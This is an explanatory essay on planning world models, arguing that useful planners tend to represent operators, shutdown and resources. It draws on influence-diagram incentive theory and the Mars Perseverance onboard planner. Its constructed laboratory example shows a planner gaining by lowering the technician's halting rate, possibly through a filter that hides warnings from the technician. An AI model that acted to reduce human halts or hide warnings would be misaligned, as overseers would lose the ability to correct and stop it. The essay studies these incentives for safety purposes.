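# Why useful formal world models tend to represent operators, shutdown and resources

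## What a planner's world model contains and what it can leave out

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a planner, decides what to do before anyone acts. The planner searches for the sequence of actions that best achieves a goal, using a model that describes the situations that can arise and how each action would change them. These models are usually narrow. A model for routing parcels covers trucks, roads and parcels, but not the dispatcher who can cancel the route or the computer that runs the planner.

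Some people who work on AI safety hope to make use of that narrowness. If the model doesn't represent the planner's supervisors, off switch or computing budget, the planner seems unable to plan to mislead the supervisors, guard the switch or enlarge the budget. This matters in practice because some proposals would check an AI system against an explicit mathematical model of the world, and somebody has to decide what goes into that model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out one such proposal. The argument against this hope is that supervisors, switches and budgets affect how plans turn out, so a designer who wants better plans has a reason to include them.

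### The parts of a planning model

*LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) gives the textbook definition of a planning problem, which has five parts, ⟨S, s_I, s_G, A, T⟩. S is the set of possible states. A state assigns values to a fixed list of variables, which are the quantities or facts that the model tracks, such as whether a truck is at the depot. s_I is the starting state, and s_G is the set of states that count as reaching the goal. A is the set of actions. The transition function T gives the state s′ that follows when action a is taken in state s, written T(s, a) = s′. A plan is a list of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ such that each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds after the last one. Often many plans reach the goal, and the planner also has a quantity to minimise, such as total time.

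A formal world model is an explicit mathematical description of the states a world can be in and how actions change them. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, adds that the mathematics models a particular world only when somebody specifies how its variables relate to things one can observe there. The model's fidelity is how closely its predictions match what happens, for the things that matter to the plan. People write such models by hand, often in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Large language models now draft them as well, and Tantakoun and colleagues review about 80 papers on that practice. Either way, a person can read the list of variables and remove some before the planner runs.

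Self-driving laboratories, in which software picks experiments and robots carry them out, are a good example of what a planner's world model contains. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing ones can run only the procedures their engineers built them for. *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (McDannald, Tisaranni and Joress, 2026) describes the scheduler for one such platform, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which makes porous crystals called metal-organic frameworks. An AI program requests a batch of samples, and the scheduler searches for start times that finish the whole batch soonest.

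The NIST model covers each step of a synthesis, how long it takes and which instrument it needs. It also includes hardware constraints. Nobody can add a vial to a centrifuge that is already spinning, so samples that share a run must start together. Reactions that share a heater block must end together, because the pressure makes it dangerous to open one slot before the whole block has cooled. The paper describes no variables for the electricity supply, an off switch or staff, although people mix the stock solutions by hand.

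A simple laboratory planner illustrates the argument. Its model contains the stage of each sample (waiting, mixed, heated, washed or dry), whether each instrument is free, and the time elapsed. The planner can mix, heat, wash and dry samples, and its goal is to have every sample dry as early as possible. Its operator is a technician who supervises it and can approve, correct or halt it. The model has no variable for the technician, the power supply or the off switch.

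### What the search compares

Suppose the planner works backwards from the goal of having a certain sample dry. Drying requires that the sample has been washed and that a reactor is free. Each precondition becomes a subgoal, a condition worth bringing about because a later action requires it. Washing in turn requires a heated sample and a free centrifuge, heating requires a mixed sample, and so on back to the starting state. Drying needs electricity in the actual building, but no action in the model lists electricity as a precondition, so "the power is on" never becomes a subgoal.

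*Abstract Interpretation for Generalized Heuristic Search in Model-Based Planning* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2022) uses V for the set of variables in a planning problem. Preconditions test variables in V, effects assign new values to them, and the goal is a logical formula over V. Subgoals come from preconditions and the goal, so no subgoal can concern a fact u outside V. A planner that searches forwards, trying out actions and scoring where they lead, can't take u into account either, because its score depends only on modelled states. Two plans that pass through the same modelled states get the same score, even if they affect u differently.

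The NIST scheduler had a similar tie. In one example, McDannald and colleagues added eight new samples while eight older ones still had to be dried. The drying could happen at any point in a window of about three and a half days without changing when the whole set finished, so the solver rated all those schedules equally good. The researchers wanted the older samples out early so that they could start measuring them, but the quantity the solver minimised did not include that preference. They suggest eventually widening the model's scope. For now, a separate layer of software starts each step as soon as its instrument is free.

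Plans that a planner ranks equally can have very different effects when carried out. Two schedules for the small laboratory planner might finish at the same hour, but one might trip a breaker by switching on every heater at once, or leave the robot arm resting across the off switch for an afternoon. The planner could not have chosen that schedule for its effect on the switch, because the switch is not in its model, but the arm would still block a technician who reached for it. Things missing from the model also affect the plan. The NIST scheduler leaves out the robot arm's trips between instruments because modelling them would have been too cumbersome, but the trips still take time, so reactions scheduled to end at the same instant cannot end together.

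### Confinement by omission and confinement by cause

Representational confinement means keeping a planner from planning about something by leaving it out of the model. Causal confinement means limiting what the planner's actions can affect, or which effects count towards its goal, whatever the model contains. One example of causal confinement is a stop button that cuts the current to the robot arm through a circuit that the planner's commands cannot reach. Another is a scoring rule that gives a schedule no credit for gains from changing what the technician does.

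A planner can have representational confinement without causal confinement, or the reverse. The planner whose arm rests on the off switch has only representational confinement. Its world model omits the switch, so it cannot plan to block it, but its arm blocks it anyway. A planner with only causal confinement might have a detailed model of the stop button and represent the advantage of jamming it, but be unable to do so because the button is on its separate circuit, behind a guard the arm cannot open.

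*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a hypothetical limit that keeps an AI from modelling some part of reality, such as the inside of your basement, while it predicts everything else well. Yudkowsky expected trouble because most facts bear on many others, so a system built to predict well might form an equivalent of the missing model under another description. Holtman's version uses "planning worlds", deliberately inaccurate models in which pressing the stop button does not stop the agent. When people write the model by hand, the exclusion itself takes no special technique, because they can just leave the variable out.

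### Chess, where omission costs nothing

A chess planner's world model can leave out the computer it runs on. The state is the position, along with a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether the king has moved. The actions are the legal moves, and the goal is checkmate. The rules contain no off switch. Chess and Go pieces do not refer to anything in the world, as Lyre notes in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019); a knight is whatever plays the knight's part in the game. A search over positions therefore cannot represent a threat to the computer it runs on. This omission does not make the model less accurate, because a position and a legal move completely determine the next position.

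Chess is also a stock example for the opposite view. Omohundro (2008) warned that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and try to acquire resources, unless its builders took special precautions. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess while it is off. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), an essay on a Utrecht University site, objects that an optimisation algorithm has no use or meaning outside the search space that people define for it.

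The two sides are describing different planners. Omohundro's inference depends on the fact that a machine cannot play chess while it is off. A robot whose model includes that fact can draw the inference, but a program that models only the board cannot, however many moves ahead it searches.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines a planner as having "strategic awareness" if it plans with models that can predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of one safety proposal, compares developing strategies inside a comprehensive formal model of the world to developing them in chess.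 Both involve search, but a comprehensive model of the world can include an off switch, which a model of a chessboard leaves out.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on omission runs as follows.

1. The results on which people judge planners depend on energy, time, money, people and interruptions.
2. A model that includes these things gives better plans.
3. Designers compete on results, so they add them.
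4. A planner can plan to influence whatever its model represents as open to its influence, if its goal depends on that thing.

Representational confinement, which relies on leaving things out of a planner's world model, weakens as planners become more useful. It weakens by degrees, because a world model can gain variables one at a time, and a planner with a variable for electricity may still lack one for its off switch. A planner with a variable for its operator won't necessarily scheme against the operator, but omission would no longer be what prevents it.

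Carlsmith's report argues, much like premises 1 to 3, that planning with strategic awareness is useful for so many tasks that people will have incentives to build systems capable of it. Carlsmith gives usefulness more weight than any other reason to expect such systems, but warns that claims of the form "this task requires that capability" have a poor record. Some of the report's other reasons involve training. For example, a system that learns from internet text may pick up facts about its own situation whether or not anyone intended it to. A hand-written model, however, gains a variable only when someone adds it, so the argument about formal planners has to depend on designers' motives, which premise 3 covers.

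Premise 4 has an exact counterpart in the mathematics of incentives. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the decision, others are facts about the world, and others are utility, the quantity the agent maximises. An "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X is an incentive to influence X as a route to utility. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to utility. In one of the paper's examples, a program picks posts for a user. The posts shape the user's opinions, and the opinions affect clicks, which are the program's utility, so the diagram allows an incentive to influence the opinions. Whether the incentive is present depends on the numerical relationships the arrows represent. Factors that the model leaves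 out enter only as random disturbances, which the decision does not affect.

If the laboratory planner's diagram omits the power supply, no path can run through the supply. If a designer adds the supply with an arrow to the finished samples but none from the schedule, it is a forecast variable, one that the model predicts but treats as unaffected by the planner's actions. The planner can then schedule around an expected power cut but can't plan to prevent it. If the designer also draws an arrow from the schedule to the supply, because running every heater at once can trip the breaker, the supply becomes an influenceable variable, and premise 4 applies to it.

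## What a missing variable costs the plan

Premise 2, that a model with energy, people and interruptions in it gives better plans, holds for some variables and fails for others. Comparing two models separates the cases. Let M be a planner's model, and let M+X be the same model with variable X added. Write π(M) for the plan that M ranks first, and J(π) for the result of plan π when somebody actually carries it out. The value of adding X is

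J(π(M+X)) − J(π(M)).

Both terms are actual results in the world, not M's predictions for the plan it ranks highest. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a study of human planning. In one of their examples, a person wants to pull a coffee table across the living room and forgets about the couch. The plan works in the person's simplified picture of the room, but in the actual room the person stumbles over the couch. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives a more dangerous example, in which a driver who attends only to the car being overtaken may hit another one in the passing lane.

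A designer can seldom carry out both plans, so they are usually compared in a richer model instead. Riepin, Möbius and Müsgens (2020) do this for power-station investment in Europe in *Modelling uncertainty in coupled electricity and gas systems*. Their planner must choose what to build before knowing demand, renewable capacity, fuel prices and carbon prices. The carbon price in 2030, for instance, is €27 a tonne in one scenario and €84 in another. They first solve a version in which the future is certain, then hold its investments fixed and calculate their expected cost across all three scenarios. The "expected cost of ignoring uncertainty" is that figure minus the expected cost of the investments chosen by considering all three scenarios. They also repeat the exercise for one uncertain quantity at a time, which gives a separate cost for ignoring each. The method can't measure the cost of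 leaving out anything that the richer model also leaves out.

The value of a variable also depends on what J measures. Toplu-Tutay, Hasenbein and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience*, planned flood protection for 3,752 hospitals and nursing homes in Texas. Plans that minimised only expected financial losses could systematically give less protection to facilities in socially vulnerable areas. Adding a second objective, lost services weighted by vulnerability, substantially reduced disruption for a limited extra cost. The vulnerability index therefore adds a good deal to the plan when J includes disruption, but nothing when J is only money.

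### Variables that add nothing, and some that do harm

A variable can be worth nothing for several reasons. If the laboratory's mains voltage never changes, the designer can build its effect into the transition function instead of tracking it with a variable. The colour of the vials might change with every batch but not affect when samples are dry. Power cuts do affect drying, but if a backup battery carries the reactors through every cut, the best schedule is the same with or without them. This holds only while the battery works. A variable can also have a large effect on results without changing which plan is best. For example, every schedule might lose the same amount if the building closes early on Friday.

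A variable can also be valuable when the final plan never touches it. Ho and colleagues had people steer a dot through mazes and then tested which obstacles they remembered. Some obstacles lay far from the best route but strongly affected which route was best, as a wall across an apparent shortcut would. Their theory, in which people weigh the usefulness of a detail against the effort of including it, predicted which obstacles people recalled. A designer who looked only at the finished plan would see no sign of such an obstacle and might wrongly delete it from the model.

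Adding variables also requires effort to assess the new numbers and extra computing to solve the larger model. In *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, Poh and Horvitz (2013) subtract both from the expected gain. Their simplest procedure repeatedly makes the refinement with the highest net value and stops when every remaining one has a negative net value.

Alver and Precup (2023), in *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*, show how irrelevant variables increase planning time. In their example, a squirrel has to cross a grid to reach a nut while a hawk five times as fast patrols two rows above. The squirrel's position and the hawk's position and direction are relevant, while the wind, the cloud and the weather are irrelevant. Value iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of every state, takes time proportional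 to |F|²|A| per step, where |F| is the number of distinct states and |A| the number of actions. Adding one irrelevant yes-or-no variable doubles |F| and so quadruples the time per step.

Irrelevant features can also make the plan itself worse when the model's probabilities come from data. With n samples for each state and action, Alver and Precup bound the loss from planning by

(2R_max / (1−γ)²) · √( (1/2n) · log(2|F||A||Π| / δ) ).

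Here R_max is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards, |Π| is the number of plans that could come out best, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound rises slowly with |F|. They also prove that a model with every relevant feature loses nothing by omitting the rest. This follows almost directly from their definition of "relevant", and the hard part is identifying the relevant features.

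### Being right about value and wrong about the rest

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, have a name for the idea that a model can be wrong about most of the world and still produce the best plan. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build it from the Bellman operator, which is a single step of looking ahead:

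T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ·v(S′) ].

A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and v is a function that assigns each state a number. In state s, the Bellman operator for π adds the expected reward of the next action A to the expected discounted value that v assigns to the next state S′. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if their Bellman operators give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will therefore get the same results from either model.

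Fewer models qualify as the planner has to consider more policies and functions. Suppose there are |S| states and |A| actions, and the rewards are known. With m policies and k functions that are independent in a suitable sense, the set of acceptable transition models has dimension at most |S|(|S||A| − mk). When m = |A| and k = |S|, the dimension is zero and only the true model remains.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax the requirement so that a model only has to give each policy its true long-run value. Many wrong models can meet this requirement even when it covers every policy, and the best policy under any of them is also best in the environment. If a state consists of two parts, x and y, and y never affects value, a model may give y any behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as "a task-relevant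 misspecification".

The principle works in practice. In the 2020 experiments, which included simple navigation and catching games, models fitted for value equivalence led to better policies than models fitted to predict the next state, especially when the models had little capacity. The 2021 paper argues that MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that plans with a learned model, approximately minimises a value-equivalence error. *VPFlow* (2026), a planner, uses the same principle. Its predictions don't have to match future states as long as they have the same value.

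This partly helps representational confinement, because a designer can omit operators and switches without making the plan worse when they don't affect the value of any available policy. When they do, a value-equivalent model has to capture that effect somehow, although it needs no variable named "operator" to do so.

The guarantee also depends on which policies the model has to get right. The 2021 paper considers a set of policies that leaves one out. A model can then be right about every policy in the set but wrong about the missing one, and if that is the only optimal policy, the planner can miss it. So a model that is good enough for a planner's present actions may stop being good enough when the planner gains a new action.

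### A laboratory that its operator may halt

In a constructed example, the laboratory planner has a ten-hour day. It can run either one ten-hour job worth 10 or five two-hour jobs in sequence, worth 1.8 each. The technician has a 10% chance of halting the laboratory in each hour. A halt ends the day, and an unfinished job is worth nothing.

In a model without halting, the long job has a value of 10 and the short jobs have a total value of 5 × 1.8 = 9, so the planner picks the long job. But that job finishes only if ten hours pass without a halt, so its actual expected value is 10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.49.

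Now the designer adds halting as a forecast variable, with a fixed rate of 10% an hour. The short jobs finish after two, four, six, eight and ten hours, so they are worth 1.8 × (0.9² + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁸ + 0.9¹⁰) = 5.00. The planner switches to them, which makes the forecast variable worth 5.00 − 3.49 = 1.51.

Finally, suppose that an action subtracts 0.2 from the plan's value but cuts the hourly rate to 2%, and that the designer includes both the action and its effect. The planner takes the action and returns to the long job, for a value of 10 × 0.98¹⁰ − 0.2 = 7.97. Taking the action and doing the short jobs would have given 7.79.

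| Halting in the model | Plan chosen | Worth according to the model | Real worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Long job | 10.00 | 3.49 |
| Forecast at 10% an hour | Five short jobs | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Influenceable, down to 2% an hour | Action, then long job | 7.97 | 7.97 |

Before its cost, the action raises the best available result from 5.00 to 8.17, so the planner would pay up to 3.17 for it.

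The forecast model is exactly right about the long job and the short jobs on their own. But if somebody added the new action to the planner without including its effect, the model would value "action, then long job" at 3.29 instead of its true value of 7.97, and the planner would not choose the best plan available.

These values depend on the rate. Below about 2.5% an hour, the long job is the better choice anyway, so forecasting halts adds no value. A bad estimate can also make the plan worse. If the true rate were 1% and the designer entered 10%, the planner would choose the short jobs and get 8.48 instead of 9.04, so the value of the variable would be −0.57.

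The designer could get the full 1.51 without including an operator, switch or halt in the model. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, review the known result that a constant risk of stopping has the same effect on plans as a discount on later rewards. If λ is the risk per unit of time, the chance of still running at time t is e^(−λt), which equals γ^t for a discount factor γ = e^(−λ). In the laboratory γ is 0.9, so a planner that multiplies each job's worth by 0.9 for every hour until the job finishes will choose the short jobs and earn 5.00, though it would look merely impatient.

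A designer who is unsure of the rate λ needs a different discount. One standard assumption is that λ has an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance of still running at time t is then 1/(1 + kt), which falls more slowly over long periods than the discount for a known rate. With the same average risk as before, the laboratory's chance of lasting ten hours rises from 35% to 49%, though the short jobs still score higher, at 5.71 to 4.87. Neither formula can represent an action that changes the risk. A discount that could would have to depend on what the planner does, which would make it a halting variable.

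### What the arrows allow

Everitt and colleagues' influence diagrams show how the second and third rows of the table differ. Let D be the schedule, H the hour at which a halt comes (or "never"), and U the day's value. The forecast model has arrows D → U and H → U. The model with the action also has D → H.

A variable has value of information if the planner could do better by observing it before deciding. The test for this uses a property called d-separation. A set of nodes Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. Z blocks a path that has an endpoint in Z, or that passes through a node W in Z along a chain (→ W →) or a fork (← W →). It also blocks a path through a collider (→ W ←) if neither W nor anything downstream of W is in Z. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision D admits value of information for a variable X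 not downstream of D if and only if, after an arrow X → D is added, X is not d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of D, given D and everything else the planner observes.

Halting passes this test in the forecast model. With an arrow H → D added, the direct path H → U stays open, so knowing about the halt in advance can help. On the 35% of days without a halt, the planner would run the long job and get 10 instead of the 9 from the short jobs. On all other days the short jobs are at least as good. Perfect foresight therefore adds only 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 to the average day, raising it from 5.00 to 5.35.

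A policy responds to a variable X if, in some circumstances, forcing X to a different value would change the planner's decision D. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. To test whether a diagram admits a response incentive on X, one first deletes the arrow into D from any observation that is d-separated from the downstream utility, given D and the other observations. The diagram admits the incentive if and only if a directed path from X to D remains.

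The forecast model has no path from H to D, because the planner fixes its schedule before it knows when a halt will come. Suppose the planner can read the technician's diary C in the morning, and the diary predicts halts. The path C → H → U is open, so the arrow C → D remains after the deletion, and the diagram admits a response incentive on the diary. The planner might run short jobs on inspection days and the long job on others. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers may want a response incentive on a shutdown button, since the system should stop when somebody presses it.

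A variable X has value of control if the planner would do better if it could set X itself. A diagram admits value of control for X if and only if a directed path from X to U remains after the same deletions. Halting has value of control even in the forecast model, where the planner has no action that affects H. If the planner could set H to "never", it would run the long job and earn 10, twice what it gets now.

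An instrumental control incentive requires that X be both useful to control and possible to control. Formally, there is one on X if, for every optimal policy π* and given what the planner observes (written pa),

E[U with X as it would be under decision d | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

The left side keeps everything as it is under π*, except that X takes the value it would have had if the planner had chosen d. The criterion is the one premise 4 relies on, a directed path D → … → X → … → U. The forecast model has no such path through H, but the model with the extra arrow does. The incentive also appears in the numbers. If the planner follows the optimal plan, the action followed by the long job, but halts come as they would have without the action, the day's worth drops from 7.97 to 3.29, so 4.68 of the plan's worth comes through its effect on halting.

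The arrows show only that an incentive is possible, and Everitt and colleagues say the arrows don't show how strong it is. These criteria also leave out side effects, such as a robot arm left across an unmodelled off switch.

The theorems also assume a single decision, such as a schedule fixed in the morning. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) applies a test for value of information to problems with several decisions, including one where a person suggests an action to an AI system at every step. *MONA* (2025) uses the path criterion to compare two ways of training an agent. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control incentives on every later state and reward. Under the paper's method, which rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, the agent has control incentives only on the next state and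 that step's rewards. This is causal confinement, because the later states still exist but no path leads from the action through them to what the agent maximises.

### From a forecast to something the planner can change

Operations researchers distinguish exogenous uncertainty, which decisions don't affect, from endogenous uncertainty, which they do. *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* (2023) calls the endogenous kind "much less explored". *A Two-Stage Stochastic Facility Location Problem with Endogenous Demand Learning* (2026) explains that decisions can change either the probabilities or when the planner learns the outcome. In its model, a company choosing where to build can pay to reduce the variance of its demand estimates. Some formal planners therefore do represent their influence on uncertainty, but this is not the default,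 and a designer can add a forecast without modelling how decisions affect the uncertainty.

In the laboratory, most of the gain comes from influencing halts, which adds 2.97 on top of the 1.51 from forecasting them. Better prediction could not have made up the difference. Poh and Horvitz report that the value of perfect information is an upper limit on what a designer can gain by adding variables that predict an uncertain event. Here, that limit means that adding diaries and shift rotas to the forecast model can gain at most another 0.35, however many are included. The limit doesn't apply to adding a new action. In Poh and Horvitz's example, a party host choosing between the garden and the house can study the forecast or think of using the porch.

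The 2.97 depends on the numbers chosen for the example. An action that cut the hourly rate only to 8% would add 0.41, and the planner would stay with the short jobs. The arithmetic doesn't settle the commercial question of whether a rival's planner would force a designer to pursue such gains.

The model also doesn't specify what the action is. It gives only a cost of 0.2 and a new halting rate of 2%. The action could be an honest status report that settles the technician's worries before they lead to a halt, or a filter that keeps warnings off the technician's screen. Both have the same arrows and numbers, so the planner has no reason to prefer the honest one. If the filter cost 0.1 and the report 0.2, the planner would choose the filter.

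A formal test of intention based on the arrows would not separate the report from the filter either. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that intention and instrumental control incentives share graphical criteria, and with both the report and the filter, fewer halts are a means to finished jobs. To separate them, the model would need at least one more variable, such as whether the technician knows the reactor's true temperature, and the planner's goal or constraints would have to give that variable some weight. The figure of 7.97 also assumes that halts protect nothing J counts. If the technician halts runs because reactors sometimes overheat, and J includes the reactors, a plan that hides the warnings is worth less than the table shows.

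## Energy, time and computing budgets in the model

Since October 2023, NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars has used a planner that represents energy and time. The On Board Planner schedules the rover's activities, its heating and when its computer switches off. Its engineers' published results can be used to test premise 1, that resources affect how plans turn out, and premise 2, that a model which includes resources gives better plans.

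### The padding in a rover's day

Contact with Mars is limited, so operators send a rover its instructions for one or more sols (Martian days) at a time. Before the new onboard planner, those instructions fixed the clock time of every activity, nap and heating period. An activity that ran long could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) explain in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* that operators therefore padded their time estimates until such cancellations happened in fewer than one plan in a hundred.

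The rovers lost a lot of working time to the padding. Parjan and Gaines, in *In OBP We Trust*, cite a study of the older Curiosity rover in which activities used an average of 28% less than their allotted resources. Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017), in *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*, estimated that Curiosity's spare energy and unproductive time awake would have supported another 72, 62 and 69 hours of activity in three campaigns of 19, 24 and 24 sols, respectively.

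The same study gives a reason not to expect too much from a better energy model. The largest limiting factor across the three campaigns was the rover's dependence on people on Earth, and energy was not what limited the team in the first. After a drive, for example, scientists usually had to see new images before they could choose targets, and on 41% of the mission's sols the timing of the data restricted what the rover could do next.

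### Battery charge as a variable

The On Board Planner represents the battery with a timeline, which is a forecast of its charge throughout the schedule. If the generator supplies power g and the rover uses power f, then over a period Δt the charge C changes as follows:

C(t + Δt) = min[ C_max, C(t) + (g − f)·Δt ].

C_max is the most the battery can hold. A schedule is valid only if C never falls below a minimum, C_min.

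Perseverance gets its power from a generator that turns the heat of radioactive decay into electricity. Chi, Chien and Agrawal (2019) explain in *Scheduling with Complex Consumptive Resources for a Planetary Rover* that the computer uses more power than the generator supplies whenever it is on, even if it is idle, so the battery recharges only while the computer is off. But the computer has to be on to carry out most activities and to revise the schedule.

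Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the rover's generator supplies 100 watts, its computer uses 150 watts when awake and almost nothing when asleep, and driving uses another 100. At noon the battery holds 500 watt-hours, and the minimum is 400. A two-hour drive drains the battery at a net 150 watts, or 300 watt-hours in total, so the rover needs 700 before it sets off. It can reach that charge by sleeping until two o'clock. A planner with no battery variable would start the drive at noon and run the battery down to 200. If the morning's work used less energy than expected and left 600 watt-hours at noon, a planner that reads the actual charge could start the drive at one o'clock.

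The planner builds a schedule by taking the operators' activities in order of priority. For each one, it looks for a start time that satisfies the constraints on time, energy and the order of activities. It adds any heating the activity needs, and a wakeup and a shutdown if the computer would otherwise be asleep. If the computer is already due to be awake around that time, the planner extends the waking period, because the rover must stay off for a minimum time after each shutdown. The planner never moves an activity after placing it.

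These shortcuts save computing but can produce a worse schedule. Chi and colleagues compared three ways of finding start times, and the mission adopted one that tests only selected moments. This method can miss a workable start time, but it never accepts one that the model predicts will take the battery below the minimum.

### What the rover gained

*Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in its first year, the planner saved about 10% of the energy the generator produced. It did this by reducing heating and the time the rover spent awake but idle. About half of the saved energy was wasted because the battery had no room for it, so the rover used it up by keeping its computer awake. The wasted energy was more than twice what the rover used for driving in the same period.

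One cause was that the operators' model on Earth was still too pessimistic. The minimum charge regularly limited their plans, but the lowest charge the rover reached on Mars during the year was more than 12% above that minimum, enough for nearly two hours of driving. The rover's planner could respond to the true charge only by rearranging the work the operators had given it, and they had given it too little.

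Other gains are easier to connect to results. Drives could start earlier when preceding activities finished early, and Verma and colleagues estimate that this added nearly 800 metres of driving over the year, with up to 75 metres on a single drive. The planner helped most when something went wrong. On sols 942 and 947, the rover's attempts to collect a rock sample failed partway. The planner dropped the heating and waking time for the rest of the failed activity and for later ones that depended on it, which saved about 1,000 watt-hours each time, or nearly 40% of the battery's charge. The next plan had enough energy for a third attempt, which succeeded, and for a drive of more than 300 metres.

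Representing time more flexibly also prevented some failures. On sol 1250, part of the robot arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than the models on Earth predicted. Under the old method, the first movement would have failed. The planner instead waited until the arm was warm, and both the arm activity and a later drive went ahead.

None of this is a controlled comparison, since nobody could run both methods on the same sol. Verma and colleagues say it is nearly impossible to work out what route the mission would have taken under the old method. The mechanism behind each gain is clear, though, and later results point the same way. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols. By then, operators could mark activities as optional, to run only if enough time and energy were left over. Over more than 300 sols,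 96% of these optional activities ran, adding about 7.7% to the rover's other activities. Curiosity has since gained a simpler version of this ability. It can now go to sleep early when it finishes its tasks, according to Mars Daily's *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA's Curiosity Picks Up New Skills*.

These results support premise 2, although operators on Earth had always modelled energy when planning Mars missions. The rover gained because its own planner could now read the current charge and temperatures and change the schedule in response. Much of the benefit was what Everitt and colleagues call value of information, since a fixed list of clock times could not use those readings.

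### Why the planner doesn't resist its own shutdown

Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it plays no chess while it is off. The rover's planner routinely schedules shutdowns, even though the rover does little science while its computer is off and most activities in the planner's model require the computer to be awake.

In the model, sleep raises the battery's charge, later activities need that charge, and the computer wakes when there is more to do. Arrows in its causal diagram therefore run from the schedule to whether the computer is on, and from there to the completed activities. By the criterion in *Agent Incentives*, this path allows an instrumental control incentive on the computer's state. The incentive can favour either state, depending on the battery's charge and the activities ahead. The planner benefits from putting the computer to sleep before a long drive,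 and from keeping it awake when the battery is nearly full. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes how the planner keeps the computer awake to stop the battery charging past a limit of 99.999%.

Being awake is valuable in this model only for the activities and constraints it serves, so a planner can represent its own shutdown and have no general preference against it. This doesn't settle what a planner would do about a shutdown that brings no benefit and has no scheduled wakeup, such as a halt that an operator imposes.

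The rover's planner also has few actions it could use to resist control. It can schedule the activities that operators sent, and it can add heating, wakeups and shutdowns. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes several restrictions on it. The planner doesn't control the communication windows, the periods when the rover exchanges data with Earth. Its shutdown requests go to the same software that handles shutdown commands from Earth. That software checks that the rover won't sleep through a communication window. Separate fault monitors watch the battery, the temperatures and the power draw.

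These restrictions are causal confinement, and most were already in place to protect the rover from mistakes in human commands. NASA's engineers could give the planner a detailed model of energy and sleep because they did not rely on it lacking that information.

### When planning itself takes time

The planner's own computing is another resource. Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 megahertz, and about 90 software tasks share it. Gaines reports that building a schedule takes 6 seconds on average but can take tens of seconds, so an activity due to start immediately might already be late when the new schedule is ready.

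The solution is a "commit window", a short period at the start of each new schedule in which the planner can't place new activities. A second program, the plan controller, manages the activities already committed to that period and starts them when their conditions hold. If scheduling takes r seconds and the window lasts w, the new schedule is ready in time as long as r ≤ w. A longer window gives scheduling more time to finish but can leave the rover idle for w − r seconds. The controller recovers some of this time by starting the next activity early if everything it needs is available.

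The best window depends on r, which varies. Engineers built a model that predicted r from the number of activities, the heating they were likely to need and how long the previous run took. Runs get shorter later in a plan, when fewer activities remain, so the planner could have used a shorter window then. Chien reports that the team decided the gain was not worth the extra software and testing, so the rover uses a fixed window. Its planning model therefore allows a constant amount of time for the planner to run.

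That decision limits how far premise 3 applies. Waldram lists several other abilities in the rover's software that the mission never switched on, including one for optimising data volume, because they weren't useful enough to operators to justify testing and supporting them. This is close to Poh and Horvitz's rule of refining a model only while the net value is positive. Testing and support are unusually demanding on a spacecraft, where a software error can end a mission. A company with less demanding tests might have kept the runtime model.

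The Mars 2020 team decided how much of the rover's processor the planner gets. According to *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner* (Gaines, 2022), other tasks would keep interrupting the planner at low priority and its schedules would arrive late, but at a higher priority it could delay the software that steers the rover around obstacles. The team gave it the higher priority and limited replanning to events such as a failed activity or one that ends much too early. They also capped the number of activities it considers at once. The planner has no action that changes its priority or that cap.

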